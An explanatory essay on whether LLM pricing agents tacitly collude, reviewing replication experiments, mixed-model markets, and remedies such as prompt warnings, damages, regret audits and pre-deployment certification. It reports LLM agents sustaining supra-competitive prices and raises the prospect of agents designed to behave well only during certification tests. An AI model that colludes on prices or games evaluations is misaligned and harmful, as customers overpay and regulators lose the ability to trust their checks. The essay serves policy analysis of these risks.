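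Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, said in 2017 that businesses would be held responsible for what their automated systems do. But this matters only if what the systems do is illegal, and tacit collusion generally isn't. In 2018 the UK's competition authority judged shared pricing software the most immediate risk and thought autonomous collusion possible only in principle. In 2023 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, raised the idea of widening the legal definitions of "agreement" and "concerted practice". These statements all predate the LLM pricing experiment.

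Chen thinks broadening the definition of an agreement is the wrong approach. In Chen's view, lawyers treat algorithms too much like people and so focus on whether they collude. Algorithms can also harm competition in ways that don't resemble a cartel. Chen would instead regulate three features: the fixed strategies to which a program commits a firm, the data it uses, and the outside companies that supply it. This would mean restrictions on data and rules on design and transparency, with antitrust law playing a secondary role.

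This approach is attractive because nobody would have to prove an agreement. Its effect would depend heavily on the particular rules, though. Limits on sharing confidential data would not have changed the LLM experiment, because neither agent had the other firm's confidential data. Sethi also warns that relying on the Federal Trade Commission Act would leave enforcement to a single agency. Private plaintiffs brought most of the algorithmic pricing cases first, and new regulations would lose the advantage of private enforcement unless they let private parties sue.

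### How commentators have used the experiment

Chen cites Fish and colleagues three times, once for the finding that LLMs are good at pricing. In the researchers' test with a single seller, only one of the five models, GPT-4, priced well. In the other two citations, Chen presents the paper as an example of scholars treating algorithms as humanlike agents. Chen accurately quotes its description of LLMs as "a completely new kind of economic agent", but the researchers were making nearly the opposite point, that AI agents need a separate analysis. They were contrasting their work with research that uses LLMs as stand-ins for human subjects. Chen's criticism still has some basis, since the researchers borrow many of their methods from experiments on people.

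Sethi and Hovenkamp do not cite the paper. Sethi's main evidence on self-taught algorithms is the older Q-learning work, which may be why the argument fits LLMs less well.

The closest parallel in the press is a Tech Policy Press article by two software engineers, Jain and Kiran (2025), titled *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* They describe current research as concerned with shared data and reinforcement learning, and do not name Fish and colleagues, who had by then been circulating results on prompt wording for more than a year.

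Jain and Kiran ran an experiment in which two Gemini agents each ran a firm and chose how much to produce of two products. The total supply determined the prices. Both agents saw past prices and quantities, but not each other's profit or strategy. Jain and Kiran told the agents either to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics or to produce efficiently and balance supply with demand, and ran each version for ten rounds. With the efficiency prompt, each firm took over one product within two rounds, while with the aggressive prompt the firms had only partly specialized after five. Jain and Kiran conclude that harmless-sounding language can speed up collusion.

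The result is consistent with the pricing experiment, where the prompt that mentioned undercutting led to lower prices, but it is much weaker evidence. Fish and colleagues ran each of their prompts 21 times for 300 periods, while Jain and Kiran describe one ten-round run for each of theirs. They also report no profits and no competitive benchmark. If each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, specializing might simply be efficient. Jain and Kiran suggest that efficiency language lets agents communicate more clearly, but they did not test this.

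Jain and Kiran call for firms to disclose and test their prompts, and for regulators to say when similar prompts could make firms liable. Under current law, similarity alone would prove very little, because two shopkeepers who each ask an LLM to "maximize revenue" have probably just chosen the most obvious words to describe their business.

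## Does the evidence support regulating or auditing pricing agents?

A new rule on pricing agents would help customers only if LLMs also keep prices high outside the original experiment and some remedy reliably lowers them. Later experiments support the first condition fairly well, though the effect varies widely between models. The evidence for any particular remedy is much weaker.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

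The clearest failure to replicate comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a paper from the consultancy Keystone by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues. They ran the two-seller market with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, using P1, the wording that had led to the higher prices with GPT-4. Each run lasted 3,000 periods instead of 300. Over eight runs per model, prices generally drifted down to the competitive benchmark. The researchers suggest that smarter models compete harder.

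The GPT-4o result is weak evidence because it found the monopoly price in only 33% of its trials as a single seller. Fish and colleagues had excluded models that failed this test, since an agent that can't price well alone may charge low prices out of incompetence. The o3-mini result is harder to dismiss because o3-mini passed every time. But it needed 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, and the GPT-4 runs had stopped at 300. An agent that changed its price every hour would reach the competitive price in three or four weeks, but one that changed it daily would need well over a year, and customers might overpay in the meantime.

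Later results don't fit the idea that smarter models compete harder. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, although those runs also lasted only 300 periods. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Jussi Keppo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in a similar market, and it chose prices that a capable profit-maximizer would not. Two agents instructed to value future profit settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.925. By the original demand formula, two firms charging 2.31 would each earn about 24, hardly more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. When prompted to seek only immediate profit, the same model charged 1.05, barely above cost.

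Abdullah Garra came closest to repeating the original design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, running both prompts 21 times with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of the P1 runs but only 29% of the P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below the benchmark. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices in another model too, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not carry over.

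Garra's runs also cast some doubt on whether retaliation explains the high prices. If it did, one would expect agents to respond more strongly to a rival's last price under P1, the prompt that led to those prices. GPT-4 agents had done so, but Garra's DeepSeek agents responded more strongly under P2, with a coefficient of 0.165 compared with 0.077 under P1.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms will often use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market, each using a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Either all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different model, which gave 11 combinations. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods with a shortened version of P1, and measured how much of the extra profit a cartel could earn was captured by the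 sellers.

Four Claude agents captured 79% of it, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT-5 nano agents did worse than competitive sellers would, because their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05. Mixed markets captured 31% on average and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely among the mixed markets, with 92% captured in those with two Gemini and two Claude agents and only 2% in those with one agent of each kind. Lee tested seven mixed markets at once, so the evidence about any single one is fairly weak.

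Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped, whatever the state of the market. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this by charging 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85, and they earned more. Lee points out that this complicates liability, because a court looking for the firm whose agent kept prices up would find the firm that gained least.

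Keppo and colleagues found that differences in sellers' time horizons and access to data lowered prices more than differences in model size. Most of their experiments used an open DeepSeek model, with ten runs per condition. Two identical agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only current profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Against a Q-learning agent, prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, although Fish and colleagues had reported that prices stayed high in a similar pairing.

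Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But all three percentages are measured against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls when more firms compete. If the demand formula otherwise stayed the same, the comparison should be as follows:

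| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

On these figures, three agents reached the full monopoly price. Five agents never settled on a stable price, but even the cheapest of them charged about 15% too much on average. More sellers seem to help, but considerably less than the published percentages suggest.

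How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every period after reading the full price history kept prices high, as in the original experiment. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and, every so often, chose the probabilities with which software picked each price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved toward the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

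### What simulated markets leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the demand formula never changes, no new firm enters and no manager overrules the agent. Real markets could be more competitive, since a firm with unsold stock may cut its prices whatever its software recommends, or less competitive, for example if agents can exchange messages. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using LLMs for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The study of German gas stations still provides some of the best field evidence, but it concerns older software.

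The experiments show that LLM agents can keep prices high, but not how often they do so or how much it costs customers. A competition authority could find out more by collecting prices, costs and adoption dates from firms in one industry and comparing their margins before and after they adopted LLM agents. This would be cheaper than a general rule, and the authority would not have to decide in advance which agents are collusive.

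### Warnings, damages and an added competitor

Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents, with only seven runs for each prompt and condition.

| Condition | Average P1 price | Average P2 price | Competitive price | P1 runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
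| Added competitor | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Warning agents that someone was monitoring the market removed more than half of the P1 overcharge, but most P1 runs still ended above the competitive price.

Other evidence on prompt rules conflicts. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in 2026 that banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did. Yet when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At 1.04 each firm would earn about 2 per period, against 22 under ordinary competition. A firm would therefore have a strong reason to remove the instruction, and a regulator would find it hard to check what text the agent received. A mandatory phrase is a poor legal standard if it has no effect on one model and eliminates most of the seller's profit with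 another. A merchant acting in good faith might still find a warning useful, but would have to test it on the model it uses.

For the second remedy, Garra subtracted expected damages from each firm's profit every period:

adjusted profit = profit − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharges)

The probability of detection rose with the market price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only the lower profits, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Prices still fell close to the competitive level, and by the end the charge took less than 5% of the P1 agents' profit. This is encouraging, but Garra's regulator knew the competitive price exactly and collected a little money every period. In practice, damages arrive years later, if at all, and only after a court finds a violation. The test shows that agents respond when overcharging becomes unprofitable,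 but not whether an authority could make it unprofitable.

The added competitor set its prices at random around 1.47, without trying to make a profit. Both prompts then led to prices below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38. Garra acknowledges that adding this competitor both disrupts the two agents' behavior and puts ordinary competitive pressure on them, and that prices below the benchmark are not obviously a good target. An authority can't order a competitor to enter the market, although it can block mergers and remove barriers to entry. Lee's four Claude agents are also a reason not to expect too much from simply having more competitors.

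### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither the agent's code nor its prompt. The seller records each price it charged, how much it sold, and the probabilities with which its software chose among the possible prices. For every price the seller used, the auditor estimates whether it would have earned more on those same occasions by charging some other price, with rivals' prices unchanged. The total of these missed gains is the seller's calibrated regret. For a seller with unit cost c over T periods it is

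R = (1/T) × Σ_p max_q Σ_{t: p_t = p} [(q − c) x_t(q) − (p − c) x_t(p)]

where p_t is the price charged in period t and x_t(q) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that period at price q. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero.

In the GPT-4 market, if both firms charged the monopoly price, each could have earned 7 more per period by cutting its price to 1.60, so each would have a regret of at least 7 and both would fail. If both charged the competitive price, both would pass. The audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so a firm can't defend a high price by saying that a cut would start a price war. This means a seller could fail for tacit collusion that Posner's rule allows, and a legal duty to pass the audit would probably require new legislation.

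The main practical problem is data. Records show what sold at the price charged, but not what would have sold at other prices. The seller's software must therefore try every price at random now and then, and the auditor gives the rarer trials more weight. Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is accurate after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

periods, where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, r the regret the auditor tolerates, π the smallest probability of trying any price, and α the accepted chance of error. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the auditor tolerates a regret of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, and the software tries each price at least 1% of the time. The formula then gives about 1.7 billion periods. Even that tolerance is too loose, since in the paper's own two-seller example each colluding firm would gain less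 than 0.01 per period from its best price cut. The formula is a cautious guarantee, and an audit might work with far less data. But a shop that changes its price every hour sets fewer than 9,000 prices a year.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that the seller try every price. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes whatever sales would make the seller look worst. This makes it hard to hide collusion by keeping poor records, but it also creates false alarms. A shop that charged one fair price all year would fail the audit, because the auditor couldn't rule out that customers would have paid more. LLM agents often stick to one price like this. For example, 41% of Lee's Claude agents never changed their price after the thirtieth period.

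Uncertainty about costs leads to the opposite error, passing sellers that overcharge. An auditor who doesn't know a seller's cost has to pass the seller if any plausible cost would make its prices look competitive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated Q-learning sellers that overcharged, and found that the audit caught them only when it allowed a narrow range of costs. In the GPT-4 market, where a unit costs 1, two firms charging the full monopoly price would look perfectly competitive to an auditor who thought a unit might cost 1.53. The audit would probably work best for large online sellers that set prices very often and whose costs an authority can verify.

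### High prices without threats

Sethi's proposed test, which forces a price cut and looks for punishment, needs much less data. It relies on the standard view that collusion requires a threat, but Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can also arise without one.

In their model, customers buy from one of two sellers at any price up to a maximum. The first seller uses a learning algorithm whose calibrated regret shrinks toward zero, so it would pass Hartline's audit. The second ignores its rival and draws each price at random from a fixed distribution that favors very high prices. The first seller learns that it usually earns more by charging slightly less than a very high price. Both end up with a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, and if the distribution is chosen correctly, neither could gain by switching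 to another algorithm. An auditor looking for punishment would find none, because the second seller never reacts to the first.

Researchers disagree about what follows from this, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reported in October 2025. Jason Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with vanishing calibrated regret. The second seller would then be breaking the rule, and if everyone complied, prices would fall. Aaron Roth, a coauthor of the proof, offers no remedy and doubts that the second seller has done anything wrong. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he said, adding that this hasn't historically been illegal. Hartline's rule would in effect require sellers to price well, which could be hard for a small shop. It would also have to cover every seller in a market, and Hartline concedes that it would not prevent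 all bad outcomes when algorithms compete with people.

The proof concerns simple algorithms in a stylized market, but Lee's experiment suggests that the problem also matters in practice. Once prices had settled, the Gemini agents usually did not respond when a rival undercut them. Many would probably pass a test that checks whether agents punish undercutting, even while charging close to the monopoly price.

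### Testing agents before firms use them

A regulator could instead certify pricing agents in advance. Hartline and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A seller could submit a mathematical proof that its algorithm meets a formal standard, or the regulator could run every algorithm through the same simulated markets and set a pass mark. Nobody can yet write such a proof for an LLM's pricing, so only the simulation method is currently available for LLM agents.

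*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), which Gonczarowski and Shorrer also worked on, shows what a simulation might measure. It turns the pricing experiment into a small, preliminary test that places a model on a scale from competitive to collusive. Two further scores measure whether the model behaves consistently and whether it can do the task when it has a single clear goal. The second, a competency score, is especially useful for certification, because without it a regulator might approve GPT-4o as competitive based on Keystone's runs, although GPT-4o often couldn't find a profitable price even without a rival.

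Fish and colleagues also reworded a companion test of patience in 36 ways, and its scores barely changed. A regulator could not assume the same for pricing, where switching between prompts P1 and P2 changed the result. The certificate would have to cover a particular model, prompt and setup, and Lee's results suggest that it should also name the competitors. It would soon be out of date, since developers replace their models every few months.

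Hartline, Long and Zhang also caution that regulators can test only a tiny fraction of the situations an agent will face, and that a firm could design its software to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Certification would therefore tend to pass agents that later overcharge. If merchants could cite a certificate in their defense, certification might even make them harder to sue.

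An outright ban avoids these measurement problems. San Francisco has prohibited the use of algorithms to set rents, so the city doesn't have to decide which algorithms collude. But the ban also covers software that would have lowered rents, and it would be hard to enforce against a landlord who asks an LLM what to charge.
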